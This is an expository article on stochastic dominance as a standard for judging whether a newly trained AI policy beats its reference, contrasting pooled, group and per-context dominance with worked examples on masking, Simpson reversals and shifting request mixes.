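# Pooled versus context-conditional dominance: should a policy beat its reference overall, or for every prompt, state and group?

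## Comparing a policy with a reference by its whole distribution of outcomes

Stochastic dominance compares two uncertain prospects by their whole distributions of outcomes rather than by their averages. One prospect dominates another if, for every level of outcome, it is at least as likely to exceed that level. Economists use this relation to rank investments and income distributions without needing to know each investor's attitude to risk. Researchers who train AI systems have adopted it as a requirement that a newly trained system dominate the one it replaces. The requirement is precise only once someone specifies which outcomes to compare. These might be the outcomes of all uses together, of each group of users, or of each single request, and the same system can pass under one choice and fail under another.

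### Policies, contexts and returns

A *policy* is a rule, possibly random, that maps each situation to an action. A language model is a policy, with the prompt as the situation and the response as the action. The same model will often answer the same prompt differently on a second try, so *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) defines the policy as a function from prompts to probability distributions over responses. The randomness enters at each token (a word or a piece of one). The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it (*Probe with Participation Trophies*, 2026). A *context* is whatever is fixed before the policy acts, such as a prompt, the state of a machine, a particular user, or the group a user belongs to.

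A *reference policy* is the existing policy that a new one is compared with. For language models, it is typically the model after supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to imitate example responses. Developers often follow this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose between pairs of responses, a reward model learns from their choices to score any response to any prompt, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the score. The standard objective, which *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives in full, also subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The penalty limits how different the two policies can become, but finding out whether the new policy's outcomes are better or worse requires comparing the two policies' returns.

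The *return* is the total reward from one use of the policy. For a single response, it is the reward of that response. For a task with many steps, Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) gives later rewards less weight. The return is random, and ordinary reinforcement learning aims to raise its expectation, the average over prompts and responses.

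### First-order stochastic dominance

The *cumulative distribution function* (CDF) of a return describes its whole distribution. F(t) is the probability that the return is t or less, and it rises from 0 to 1 as t increases. A lower curve is better because it means the policy is less likely to get a return of t or less.

Write F_new for the new policy's CDF and F_ref for the reference policy's. The new policy has *first-order stochastic dominance* over the reference, or simply dominates it, when

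F_new(t) ≤ F_ref(t) for every t.

The inequality is weak, so a policy dominates itself. Much theoretical writing also requires the inequality to be strict for at least one t. Davidson and Duclos (2006), in *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance*, drop this requirement, arguing that no statistical test could tell the two versions apart. The weak version also fits when a policy only has to do no worse than its reference. The direction reverses when higher numbers are worse. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, use a cost that measures harmfulness, so they want the reference policy's costs to dominate the new policy's.

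According to the survey *Stochastic Dominance and Expected Utility*, versions of stochastic dominance were in use by 1932, but its extensive development in economics, finance and statistics began only in 1969–1970. *Ordered Families of Distributions* (Lehmann, 1955) compared several ways to define what it means for one distribution to tend to produce larger values than another.

Dominance has an equivalent form in terms of quantiles that is often easier to think with. The quantile Q(p) is the smallest return t for which F(t) is at least p, so Q(0.05) marks the top of the worst 5 percent of outcomes. The new policy dominates exactly when Q_new(p) ≥ Q_ref(p) for every p between 0 and 1. Loosely, if one sorts each policy's outcomes from worst to best, the new policy's outcome is at least as good at every rank. Because this compares outcomes by rank and not by occasion, the new policy can dominate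 and still do worse than the reference on a particular prompt on a particular day.

Dominance can also be stated in terms of preferences. Let a utility function u express how much each return is worth to some person, and let u be non-decreasing, so that the person never minds getting more. The new policy dominates exactly when its expected utility is at least as high as the reference policy's for *every* such u. *Stochastic Dominance*, lecture notes from a 2010 MIT course in microeconomic theory, contains a short proof. Suppose dominance holds. Draw a return x from the reference policy and replace it with the return that has the same rank under the new policy. For continuous distributions, the replacements follow exactly the new policy's distribution, and each is at least as large as the x it replaced, so expected utility is at least as high for every non-decreasing u. Now suppose dominance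 fails, so that F_new(t*) > F_ref(t*) at some threshold t*. Consider a person who cares only about exceeding t*, with u equal to 1 above t* and 0 otherwise. Their expected utility is 1 − F(t*), which is lower under the new policy.

Choosing u(x) = x shows that dominance implies a mean at least as high, as Wu and colleagues note. The converse is false.

### A higher average without dominance

Suppose an assistant answers medical questions, and a response scores 0 if it is harmful, 1 if it is acceptable and 3 if it is excellent. Two candidate policies might replace the reference.

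| | Reference | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of return 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Probability of return 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Probability of return 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| F(0) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| F(1) | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Mean return | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

Policy A has the highest mean of the three but does not dominate the reference, because its F(0) is 0.2 and the reference's is 0.1. The reference does not dominate policy A either, because its F(1) is 0.7 and policy A's is 0.4. The two are incomparable, as are many pairs of distributions, because dominance is only a *partial order*. Policy B dominates the reference, although its mean is lower than policy A's.

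Policy B differs from the reference only in moving 0.2 of probability from acceptable answers to excellent ones, so it dominates the reference. Policy A moves 0.3 from acceptable to excellent, but also 0.1 from acceptable to harmful. Chittepu and colleagues measure a failure of dominance by adding up the quantile gaps where the policy scores below the reference. Policy A scores 1 point below the reference over the ranks from 0.1 to 0.2, a total loss of 0.1, and 2 points above it over the ranks from 0.4 to 0.7, a total gain of 0.6. Its mean is therefore higher by 0.5, but it does not dominate the reference, because dominance requires that the policy score no lower at any rank.

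People could reasonably disagree about policy A. Someone who ranks policies by expected reward puts it first. Someone who values a harmful answer at −10, an acceptable one at 0 and an excellent one at 1 puts it last, with an expected utility of −1.4, compared with −0.7 for the reference and −0.5 for policy B. Both prefer B to the reference, as does anyone else who prefers more reward to less.

### Why ask for so much

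One reason to require dominance is that a limit on average harm does not control the bad tail, the small share of outcomes that are far worse than usual. As Liu and colleagues point out, very safe responses can offset harmful ones in the average. One remedy is to measure the tail with the *conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. In the example above, CVaR at α = 0.2 is 0.5 for the reference and policy B, and 0 for policy A. But someone has to choose α, and Liu and colleagues doubt that one level could suit all applications and users. Requiring dominance avoids this choice. CVaR is an average of the lowest quantiles, so a policy whose quantiles are all at least as high as the reference's also has at least as high a CVaR for every α. The same is true of any other weighted average of quantiles with nonnegative weights. Chittepu and colleagues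 contrast a medical deployment, which may tolerate almost no harmful output, with a general assistant that can accept more risk. The operators of both would accept a policy that dominates their current one, without first agreeing on how cautious to be.

Dominance allows no loss at any threshold, so a policy with large gains and a very slightly worse tail fails, and in practice many comparisons end without a ranking. Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, combined eight automatic metrics into one score, computed it on about 5,000 samples, and found that the models' quantile curves gave no clear ordering. They then used *second-order* dominance, a weaker relation that compares the average of the worst fraction p of outcomes for every p and so reflects only the preferences of risk-averse people. It ranked the models more clearly and identified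 Flan-T5, an openly available model, as the riskiest, although the mean win rate, a common benchmark summary, had placed it sixth. Policy A would still fail this weaker test, because its worst fifth of outcomes is worse on average than the reference's.

Dominance also limits tail harm only relative to the reference. Policy B dominates the reference even though it answers one question in ten harmfully, because the reference does too. If the reference is unacceptable, a separate constraint must set an absolute limit on harm.

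### Two sources of chance

A return is random because the context varies, with different people sending different prompts, and because the response can vary even when the prompt stays the same. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates these two sources with the law of total variance. The variance of a model's score equals the variance between questions of its average score on each, plus the average over questions of the variance between repeated answers. Neither part is negligible in practice. When Wang compared pairs of models on the same 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half of the standard error from rerunning the models on them.

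Averaging over the responses to each prompt and then over prompts gives the same number as averaging over everything at once. With tail measures and dominance, the result can depend on whether the prompts are pooled. Suppose one policy always earns 0 on half of all prompts and always earns 1 on the other half, while a second policy earns 0 or 1 with equal chance on every prompt. Pooled over prompts, the two policies have the same distribution of returns, so each dominates the other. On any single prompt, however, their distributions differ, because the first policy is certain to fail or certain to succeed while the second has an even chance.

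Published methods use different distributions. Chittepu and colleagues draw a prompt and a response together and compare the resulting mixture of costs. Liu and colleagues average the worst fraction α of the responses to each prompt, then average over prompts. With α = 0.5, the mixture's tail average is 0 for both of the policies just described. The prompt-by-prompt calculation gives 0 for the second policy but 0.5 for the first, because the first policy's outcome on each prompt is certain, so the worst half of its responses is no worse than the rest. Both calculations are correct, but they measure different risks, and the prompt-by-prompt one favours the policy that fails the same users every time.

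Work on risk outside language models makes the same distinction. In *Risk-averse Decision Making with Contextual Information*, Tao, Delage and Xu (2025) consider an inventory manager who sees the season and the weather before ordering and learns the demand only afterwards. The manager can assess risk over season, weather and demand jointly, or assess it given each season and weather and then assess the result across them. Tao and colleagues prove that the two procedures agree for suitable choices of risk measure, and give counterexamples in which they do not. For tasks with many steps, *Stochastically Dominant Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines the return from a given starting state and first action, so its distribution is also within one context.

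The difference matters most when the contexts are people. Davidson and Duclos state the economists' guarantee that dominance raises social welfare for welfare functions that are *symmetric*, meaning that it makes no difference who receives which income. Dominance over a mixture of users likewise ignores which user receives which outcome. Farsang, Mineiro and Zhang (2022), in *Conditionally Risk-Averse Contextual Bandits*, call the risk over contexts and actions together *marginal* and the risk within each context *conditional*. They argue for using conditional risk when moving risk from one context to another is unacceptable. Their example is a software provider that has promised each customer a quality of service, and so can't make up for unreliable service to one customer with reliable service to another.

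## Dominance overall, in each group and in each context

The choice between marginal and conditional risk arises for dominance too. Let P(x) be the probability that context x comes up, and let F(t|x) be the probability that a policy's return is t or less in that context. The policy's overall CDF is the average of its CDFs in the separate contexts, weighted by how often each context occurs:

F(t) = Σ P(x) F(t|x).

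If there is a continuum of contexts, an integral replaces the sum. For a group g of contexts with total probability P(g), the group's CDF F(t|g) is the same kind of average, taken only over the contexts in g and with weights P(x)/P(g). A developer can then ask for any of these:

- *Pooled dominance*: F_new(t) ≤ F_ref(t) for every t.
- *Group dominance*: F_new(t|g) ≤ F_ref(t|g) for every t and every group g in a stated division of the contexts.
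- *Per-context dominance*: F_new(t|x) ≤ F_ref(t|x) for every t and every context x, except perhaps a set of contexts of probability zero.

*Conditional dominance* refers to both group dominance and per-context dominance. Group dominance depends on how contexts are divided into groups. It is the same as pooled dominance if one group contains every context, and the same as per-context dominance if each context is its own group.

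### Averaging the inequalities

Per-context dominance implies group dominance, which implies pooled dominance. If per-context dominance holds, then F_new(t|x) is at most F_ref(t|x) for every threshold t and every context x in a group g. Multiplying both sides by the nonnegative weight P(x)/P(g) and summing or integrating over the group shows that F_new(t|g) is at most F_ref(t|g). Repeating the step with groups in place of contexts, and P(g) as the weights, gives the pooled inequality. Contexts of probability zero don't affect these results, so the definition can ignore them.

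Shaked and Shanthikumar (2007) state the general theorem in *Stochastic Orders*. If X is stochastically smaller than Y given Θ = θ, for every value θ that a random variable Θ can take, then X is stochastically smaller than Y overall. They call the order "closed under mixtures" for this reason. Here Θ is the context, X is the reference policy's return and Y is the new policy's.

The argument requires both policies to have the same weights. They do when both face the same contexts, because the context is set before either policy acts. Vellaisamy (2014), in *Simpson's Paradox and Collapsibility*, makes the same point about proportions. If the weights are equal, an inequality that holds in every subgroup also holds in total. If an evaluator tests the new policy on this month's prompts and the reference on last month's, the weights may differ, and the new policy may do better in every group but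 worse overall, which is called a Simpson reversal.

Neither implication runs backwards. Pooled dominance only requires that, at each threshold t,

Σ P(x) [F_new(t|x) − F_ref(t|x)] ≤ 0.

A policy can therefore dominate overall while making low returns more likely in one context, if it makes them sufficiently less likely elsewhere. The offset has to come at the same threshold, so a smaller chance of scoring 1 or less can't make up for a larger chance of scoring 0. The policy also has to do better than the reference at some threshold in at least one context. Otherwise the reference would dominate in every context and therefore overall, and both policies can dominate overall only if their pooled distributions are identical.

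### A gain overall and a loss for the minority

Suppose an assistant receives 90 percent of its prompts from a majority and 10 percent from a minority, such as speakers of a less common language. Each response earns a reward of 0 (useless), 1 (adequate) or 2 (good). The reference policy treats both groups alike. The new policy is better for the majority and worse for the minority.

| | P(0) | P(1) | P(2) | F(0) | F(1) | Mean |
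|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, in each group and pooled | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| New policy, majority | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| New policy, minority | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| New policy, pooled | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.62 | 1.15 |

Under the new policy, the pooled chance of a useless answer is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.23, down from 0.30, and the pooled chance of scoring at most 1 is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.62, down from 0.70. The new policy therefore dominates the reference overall. In the minority, the chance of a useless answer rises from 0.30 to 0.50 and the chance of scoring at most 1 rises from 0.70 to 0.80, so the reference dominates the new policy there. Out of 1,000 prompts, the majority's useless answers fall from 270 to 180 while the minority's rise from 30 to 50. The pooled figures show only the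 net fall of 70.

In this example, the new policy dominates the reference overall, but the reference dominates the new policy within the minority. Everyone who prefers more reward to less therefore prefers the new policy if they care only about the pool, and the reference if they belong to the minority and care about their own answers. The new policy would no longer dominate overall if more than a third of the prompts came from the minority.

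### Pooled dominance with dominance in no context

In the example above, the new policy dominates in one group, but pooled dominance does not guarantee dominance in any group. For example, there could be two equally likely contexts, A and B, with the same three rewards.

| | P(0) | P(1) | P(2) | F(0) | F(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, reference | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A, new policy | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
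| B, reference | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, new policy | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Pooled, reference | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Pooled, new policy | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.70 |

In the pooled distribution, the new policy has the same chance of scoring 0 and a smaller chance of scoring at most 1, so it dominates. Within A the two CDFs cross, because the new policy is more likely to score 0 and also more likely to score 2. They cross the other way in B, so neither policy dominates the other in either context. The new policy mostly moves the gamble from B to A, which the pooled distribution does not show.

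A check on averages would miss this, because the mean return in A is 1 under both policies and the mean in B rises from 1 to 1.1. But suppose that the prompts in A ask about medicines, where users mainly want to avoid a useless answer (a return of 0), and those in B ask for advertising slogans, where only a 2 is of any use. The new policy cuts the chance of avoiding a 0 in A from 1 to 0.5, and the chance of a 2 in B from 0.5 to 0.1. Both groups of users are then worse off by their own standards.

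This doesn't contradict the link between dominance and expected utility, because pooled dominance guarantees at least as high an expected utility only when the same non-decreasing utility function u applies in every context. Per-context dominance guarantees it even when each context x has its own non-decreasing function u_x. Per-context dominance is also necessary for this stronger guarantee. If dominance fails in some context x* that has positive probability, let u_x* be 1 for returns above the threshold where it fails and 0 otherwise, and let every other u_x be constant. The new policy then has lower expected utility overall. Whether to accept pooled dominance or require dominance in each context therefore depends partly on whether a return of 1 means the same thing on every prompt.

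### Ex ante, interim and ex post

Economists faced a similar choice in defining efficiency for people with incomplete information. Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, compare six concepts of efficiency. These differ in the stage at which welfare is evaluated and in whether they include incentive constraints, the limits that arise because people may misreport what they know. At the *ex ante* stage, nobody has learned any private information. At the *interim* stage, each person knows only their own, and at the *ex post* stage, all of it is public.

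Hahn and Yannelis (1997), in *Efficiency and incentive compatibility in differential information economies*, give formulas for the first two stages. Ex ante expected utility averages a person's utility over all states of the world. Interim expected utility averages it only over the states the person cannot tell apart from the true one, dividing by the total probability of those states. F(t|g) relates to F(t) in the same way. Pooled dominance corresponds to the ex ante viewpoint of someone who does not yet know which context they will face, and group dominance to the interim viewpoint of a user who knows only their group.

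Per-context dominance corresponds to the ex post stage as defined in *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2025). The paper's "outcome" maps each state to a probability distribution over actions, as a policy does. Ex post efficiency evaluates an outcome in each state separately, before the action is drawn. The correspondence is not exact, because ex post efficiency compares the expected payoffs of several players, while dominance compares the whole distribution of a single return.

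Per-context dominance implies pooled dominance, but the implication runs the other way for efficiency. Arieli and colleagues note that ex ante efficiency implies ex post efficiency in every state. The two results are consistent because an arrangement is efficient when no feasible alternative improves on it. Ex post improvements have to hold state by state, so they are harder to find, and more arrangements count as ex post efficient. Čopič (2017), in *Robust Efficient Decision Rules*, likewise ranks his ex post notion of efficiency as weaker than the interim and ex ante notions. Arieli and colleagues also prove that, in their finite model, an outcome is ex ante efficient exactly when a single set of positive weights on the players' payoffs justifies it in every state. Ex post efficiency lets those weights change from state to state, much as per-context dominance lets the utility function change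 from prompt to prompt.

The strength of an ex ante argument depends on whether people are actually uncertain about which context they will face. A user who sends many kinds of prompts will meet contexts in something like their natural proportions, and can reasonably accept a loss on one kind for a larger gain on others. But a speaker of the minority language in the running example will never be a majority user. The 90 percent chance of gaining is hypothetical for them, and an argument from pooled dominance requires them to disregard what they already know. Economists have disagreed about this for decades. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) quotes Atkinson and Stiglitz, who reported in 1980 that some writers treat ex ante welfare as the natural criterion while others find it unacceptable as a basis for taxation. Holmstrom and Myerson also give an example in which everyone in the economy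 may reject an incentive-efficient rule, so efficiency does not guarantee consent.

### How finely to condition

Anyone who asks for conditional dominance has to say what to condition on. Philosophers call this difficulty the *reference class problem*. An individual belongs to several classes at once, and the statistical evidence may differ between them (Buchholz 2023, *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem*). Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of the problem affect the classical, logical, propensity and subjectivist interpretations of probability, not just the frequency interpretation that many people blame for it. Changing one's theory of probability is therefore unlikely to settle which F(t|·) matters to a given user.

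If one division refines another, splitting its groups without regrouping them, then dominance in every part of the finer division implies dominance in every part of the coarser one, by the averaging argument. The converse is false, even within the majority of the running example. Suppose half of the majority's prompts are short and half are long, and the reference gives 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 on both kinds. If the new policy gives 0, 0.4 and 0.6 on short prompts and 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 on long ones, the majority as a whole still gets 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The new policy then dominates in the majority as a whole, even though the reference dominates on the long prompts.

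A policy can dominate its reference in every group under several overlapping divisions and still do worse where those groups intersect. Suppose rewards are 0 or 1, so that dominance only compares failure rates, and the reference fails 30 percent of the time everywhere. Prompts come in two languages and on two topics, with all four combinations equally common. The new policy fails 40 percent of the time on law in the first language and on medicine in the second, and 10 percent of the time on the other two combinations. It then fails 25 percent of the time in each language and on each topic, so it dominates in all of these groups, but users with a legal question in the first language are worse off.

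Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, distinguish the difficulty of estimating one individual's probability from the difficulty that can arise when a system makes predictions about many individuals at once. A user deciding whether to switch to the new policy needs only the class that best describes their own case, but a developer whose requirement covers everybody needs a division into classes that is defensible for all users at once. This is easy for the software provider in Farsang and colleagues' example, because its contracts name the customers and so fix the division.

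For a language model, a natural finer division is the individual prompt, but people with different needs can send the same prompt. Suppose two users ask the same question about a painkiller dose, and one of them mentioned a kidney disease in an earlier conversation. If the model has access to that conversation, the context is the prompt together with its history, and the model can answer the two users differently. If it doesn't, both users face the same distribution of responses, although the same response may help one and harm the other. Dominance on the prompt then averages over the two users, so it can hold even if the policy does worse than its reference for the user with the disease. An evaluator with medical records could still require dominance for each user separately, but the policy would have to meet both requirements with one distribution of responses.

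One could condition further on the random seed, the number that starts the sampling of a response. Given the prompt and the seed, the response is fixed, so dominance would require the new policy to score at least as high as the reference on every draw. That would conflict with some accepted practices. *What is the general Welfare?* points out that randomized experiments treat people equally before the draw and unequally after it, and that this combination makes them informative.

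A seed also has no shared meaning for two different models, so the verdict depends on how one pairs their draws. If the draws are independent, even an exact copy of the reference fails. In the running example, where returns of 0, 1 and 2 have probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the copy scores below the original when the original gets 1 and the copy 0, or the original gets 2 and the copy 0 or 1. This happens with probability 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.33. With independent draws, a policy passes only if its worst possible return is at least as good as the reference's best.

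A more lenient pairing matches the two policies' returns by rank, as in the earlier proof about expected utility, and never puts the dominating policy behind. Shaked and Shanthikumar prove that a pairing that never puts one policy behind exists only if that policy dominates the other. Let U be the shared rank, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. For the majority in the running example, the new policy gets 1 and the reference gets 0 when U is between 0.2 and 0.3, the new policy gets 2 and the reference gets 1 when U is between 0.6 and 0.7, and their returns are equal otherwise. So if the evaluator may choose the pairing, a requirement on every draw is the same as per-context dominance, and if the draws are independent, almost no policy can meet it. The finest division that gives a usable requirement therefore includes everything determined before the policy's own random draw, but not the draw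 itself.

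## How an overall improvement can hide or reverse what happens in subgroups

Pooled and group results can disagree in two ways. *Masking* occurs when the new policy dominates the reference overall but does worse in some group, as it does for the minority in the running example. It requires only that groups respond differently to the change of policy. In a *Simpson reversal*, every group moves one way and the total moves the other. This requires the two policies to face different mixes of contexts, so an evaluator can remove it by comparing them on the same mix. Masking can remain even in a perfectly run comparison, and someone then has to decide whether the group's loss is acceptable.

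### Telling masking from reversal

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) opens with figures from Simpson's 1951 paper. Of 52 patients, 40 received a treatment and 12 did not, and half of each group recovered. Among the men, 8 of 13 treated patients recovered (61.5 percent), against 4 of 7 untreated ones (57.1 percent). Among the women, 12 of 27 treated patients recovered (44.4 percent), against 2 of 5 untreated ones (40 percent). Treated patients recovered more often within each sex but not overall, because about two thirds of them were women, who recovered less often than men with or without the treatment, while most of the untreated patients were men. If women had made up an even larger share of the treated group, the treatment would have looked worse overall than no treatment.

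With two groups, the comparison in each group and in the total can come out higher, lower or equal, which makes 27 combinations. Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay (2021), in *Simpson's Paradox*, list them all and prove that each can occur. They reserve the word "paradox" for the four in which both groups strictly favour the same option and the total does not. This excludes masking, where the total improves while the groups move in opposite directions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise says that in a Simpson reversal the relationship flips in all subpopulations, not just some.

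Recent work on AI and data analysis often ignores this distinction. *De-paradox Tree* (2026) uses "Simpson's paradox" both for reversals caused by an unequal mix and for cases where subgroups simply differ and some oppose the total. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examines how training a language model to be fairer on one attribute affects its other biases. The aggregate analysis showed no harmful spillover, but splitting the results by context showed significant losses in ambiguous contexts for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability status. The paper invokes Simpson's paradox, but if its scores are averages over one fixed set of questions, this is masking, where gains in some contexts offset losses in others.

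### Why the same mix rules out a reversal

For a threshold t, let p_g be the chance that the new policy's return exceeds t in group g, and q_g the same chance for the reference. Let u_g and v_g be the shares of group g among the contexts that the new policy and the reference respectively face. The difference between the two totals splits into two parts:

Σ u_g p_g − Σ v_g q_g = Σ v_g (p_g − q_g) + Σ (u_g − v_g) p_g.

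The sum with v_g is the change within groups, weighted by the reference's mix. The sum with u_g − v_g is the effect of the change in mix. If both policies face the same mix, the second sum is zero and the total change is a weighted average of the group changes, so the total cannot fall unless some group loses.

Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, call a comparison fair if and only if the two sides use identical subgroup weights, and conclude that Simpson's paradox cannot arise in a fair comparison. A reversal therefore proves that the weights differ, but weights can also differ too little to cause one. Gong and Meng also find that a reversal is possible only when the reference's success rate in its best group exceeds the new policy's rate in its worst group.

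With equal weights, only 13 of Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay's 27 combinations remain possible. The overall result can be better, worse or unchanged when one group improves and the other gets worse, but otherwise it has to follow the groups.

Even when two policies are compared on the same mix of groups, a pooled odds ratio can understate the gain in every group. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and an odds ratio divides one policy's odds by the other's. Suppose a new policy raises success from 0.1 to 0.5 in one group and from 0.5 to 0.9 in another of equal size. The odds ratio is 9 in each group, but pooled success rises from 0.3 to 0.7, which gives an odds ratio of about 5.4. Pooling over the same mix cannot reverse a gain that every group shares. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that differences and ratios of success rates do not understate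 gains in this way.

A large enough randomised test gives both policies nearly the same mix of prompts, even in characteristics that nobody recorded, so it guards against reversals but not against masking. If a developer randomly assigned each prompt in the running example to one of the policies, the test would correctly show useless answers falling from 30 to 23 percent. A larger test would estimate that fall more precisely, but it would not reveal the minority's loss unless the developer analysed the minority separately.

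Philosophers have had a similar dispute about causes, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews. Cartwright held in 1979 that a cause must raise the probability of its effect in every background context. Dupré argued in 1984 for allowing average effects, which Eells and Sober had dismissed a year earlier as a "sorry excuse for a causal concept". The encyclopedia agrees with Dupré that an average effect is real for the population over which one averages, even if the cause lowers the probability in many parts of it. By the same reasoning, pooled dominance holds for a particular mix of contexts, but it doesn't establish whether the policy is better for a particular user's group.

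### When the new policy changes the mix

Users often give a system harder work once it improves. Suppose requests are either easy or hard, and each response either succeeds or fails.

| | Reference | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Success on easy requests | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Success on hard requests | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Share of easy requests after users adapt to each policy | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Total success | 0.80 | 0.68 |
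| Total success if 0.8 of requests are easy | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Total success if 0.4 of requests are easy | 0.60 | 0.68 |

The new policy beats the reference on both easy and hard requests but has a lower overall success rate. With the old mix of requests, switching to the new policy would have raised the success rate by 0.06, but the shift toward harder requests lowered it by 0.18, for a net fall of 0.12. The new policy's overall rate would have stayed above 0.80 if more than two thirds of requests had been easy.

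A user with a particular request should compare the success rates for that kind of request, and the new policy does better whichever kind it is. A developer choosing a policy for a given stream of requests should compare both policies' totals on that stream. The new policy's total is 0.86 against 0.80 on the old stream, and 0.68 against 0.60 on the new one. Gong and Meng describe these comparisons as choices of a common mix, which can be the population's proportions or, for one individual, all the weight on that individual's type. The raw totals, 0.68 for the new policy on the new stream and 0.80 for the old policy on the old stream, are useful for planning operations. A help desk that deals with failed requests should expect 320 per 1,000 after the switch, up from 200. Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay make the general point that whether to use the pooled table or the split one can depend on the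 question, even when the data are the same.

The success rate alone can't show whether users gain from asking for harder things. If they keep sending 800 easy requests a day and raise the hard ones from 200 to 1,200, daily successes rise from 800 to 1,360 even though the success rate drops. If they instead send 1,000 requests a day in both periods, and 600 of them are hard in the second, daily successes fall from 800 to 680. Whether that is a loss depends on how users would otherwise have handled those 600 hard tasks.

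The figures in the table would be the same if users had not adapted and the developer's software had sent the harder requests to the new policy. Difficulty would then be a *confounder*, something that influences both which policy handles a request and whether the response succeeds, and the raw gap of 0.12 would not show which policy is better. If users adapt to the policy, difficulty is a *mediator*, a step on the causal path from the policy to the outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one should hold a confounder fixed to find an effect, but not a mediator if one wants the net effect. So when users adapt, the fall of 0.12 is the net effect of the switch on the success rate, and the gains of 0.05 and 0.10 are its effects with difficulty held fixed. An analyst therefore has to know how the requests reached each policy.

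This problem is routine in logged data, because a routing rule, a pricing plan or the users themselves decided which policy handled each request. It also develops more slowly as returning users learn what a system can do or give up on it. If the people a system serves badly leave, its average rises even though no response has improved. The encyclopedia describes a similar case in baseball, where batters strike out more often despite improving against difficult pitches, because pitchers throw more of them.

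Filters have a similar effect. Suppose a filter blocks half of the hard requests and the evaluator scores only the requests that get through. The reference's success rate then rises from 0.80 to 0.84, even though the reference has not changed. Randomly assigning each request to a policy after the user has sent it gives both policies the same mix. If the developer instead randomly assigns users and follows them for a month, the mixes start equal but can drift apart. In tasks with many steps, the policy's own actions also change which states it reaches later.

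Splitting results by group can also mislead if people or requests move between the groups. Average verbal scores on the SAT, a US college admission test, rose from 501 in 1992 to 516 in 2002, but fell within every band of high-school grades, including from 619 to 607 among A+ students. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this to grade inflation: as schools graded more generously, each band lost its best students to the band above. An evaluator who labels a request "hard" whenever the user has to retry could make the same error. A better policy would move the milder hard requests into the easy group, so both groups' averages could fall even though every request did better. This can't happen if the evaluator defines groups only by what is fixed before the policy acts.

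### The sure-thing principle

A Simpson reversal appears to conflict with Savage's *sure-thing principle* (1954), a basic rule of rational choice. Under this principle, someone who would prefer option g to option f if they knew that an event had occurred, and also if they knew that it had not, should prefer g without knowing. Someone who prefers the new policy for easy requests and for hard ones should therefore prefer it before learning which kind will arrive.

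Blyth argued in 1972 that Simpson's paradox is a counterexample to the principle, or at least greatly narrows its scope. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his argument using patients in two hospitals, and the same argument applies to the requests above. Suppose a person can bet that a request drawn from those the new policy handled was a success, or make the same bet on a request the reference handled. Whether they learn that the request is easy or hard, they should bet on the new policy. Without that information they should bet on the reference, because 80 percent of its requests succeed, compared with 68 percent of the new policy's.

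However, the two bets concern different requests, and choosing one over the other changes the chance of a hard request from 0.2 to 0.6. Jeffrey's 1982 reply addresses this kind of dependence. In Savage's example, a businessman would want to buy a property whichever candidate won an election. Jeffrey added that the purchase makes the candidate the businessman dislikes more likely to win, so the businessman may reasonably decline to buy before the election. Jeffrey therefore limited the principle to choices that do not tend to bring about or prevent the events in question, and required the events to be probabilistically independent of the choice.

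Pearl (2016) considered that requirement too strong, since an association can arise without the choice causing anything. In his causal version, an action that raises the probability of an outcome in every subpopulation also raises it in the whole population, as long as the action does not change each subpopulation's share of the whole. If routing software sent the hard requests to the new policy, the logs would show an association between policy and difficulty, but Pearl's principle would still apply because switching policies would not make any request harder. The developer should therefore switch. If users change what they request in response to the policy, the condition fails, and the developer has to weigh the change in mix as one of the consequences.

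Pearl also thinks that reversals surprise people because they read ordinary proportions as causal effects. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues object that reversals are still surprising with marbles, where no causation is involved. In each of two bags, the big marbles may have a higher ratio of red to blue than the small ones, yet the small ones can have the higher ratio when the bags are combined. This objection concerns why reversals surprise people and doesn't affect Pearl's condition for making choices.

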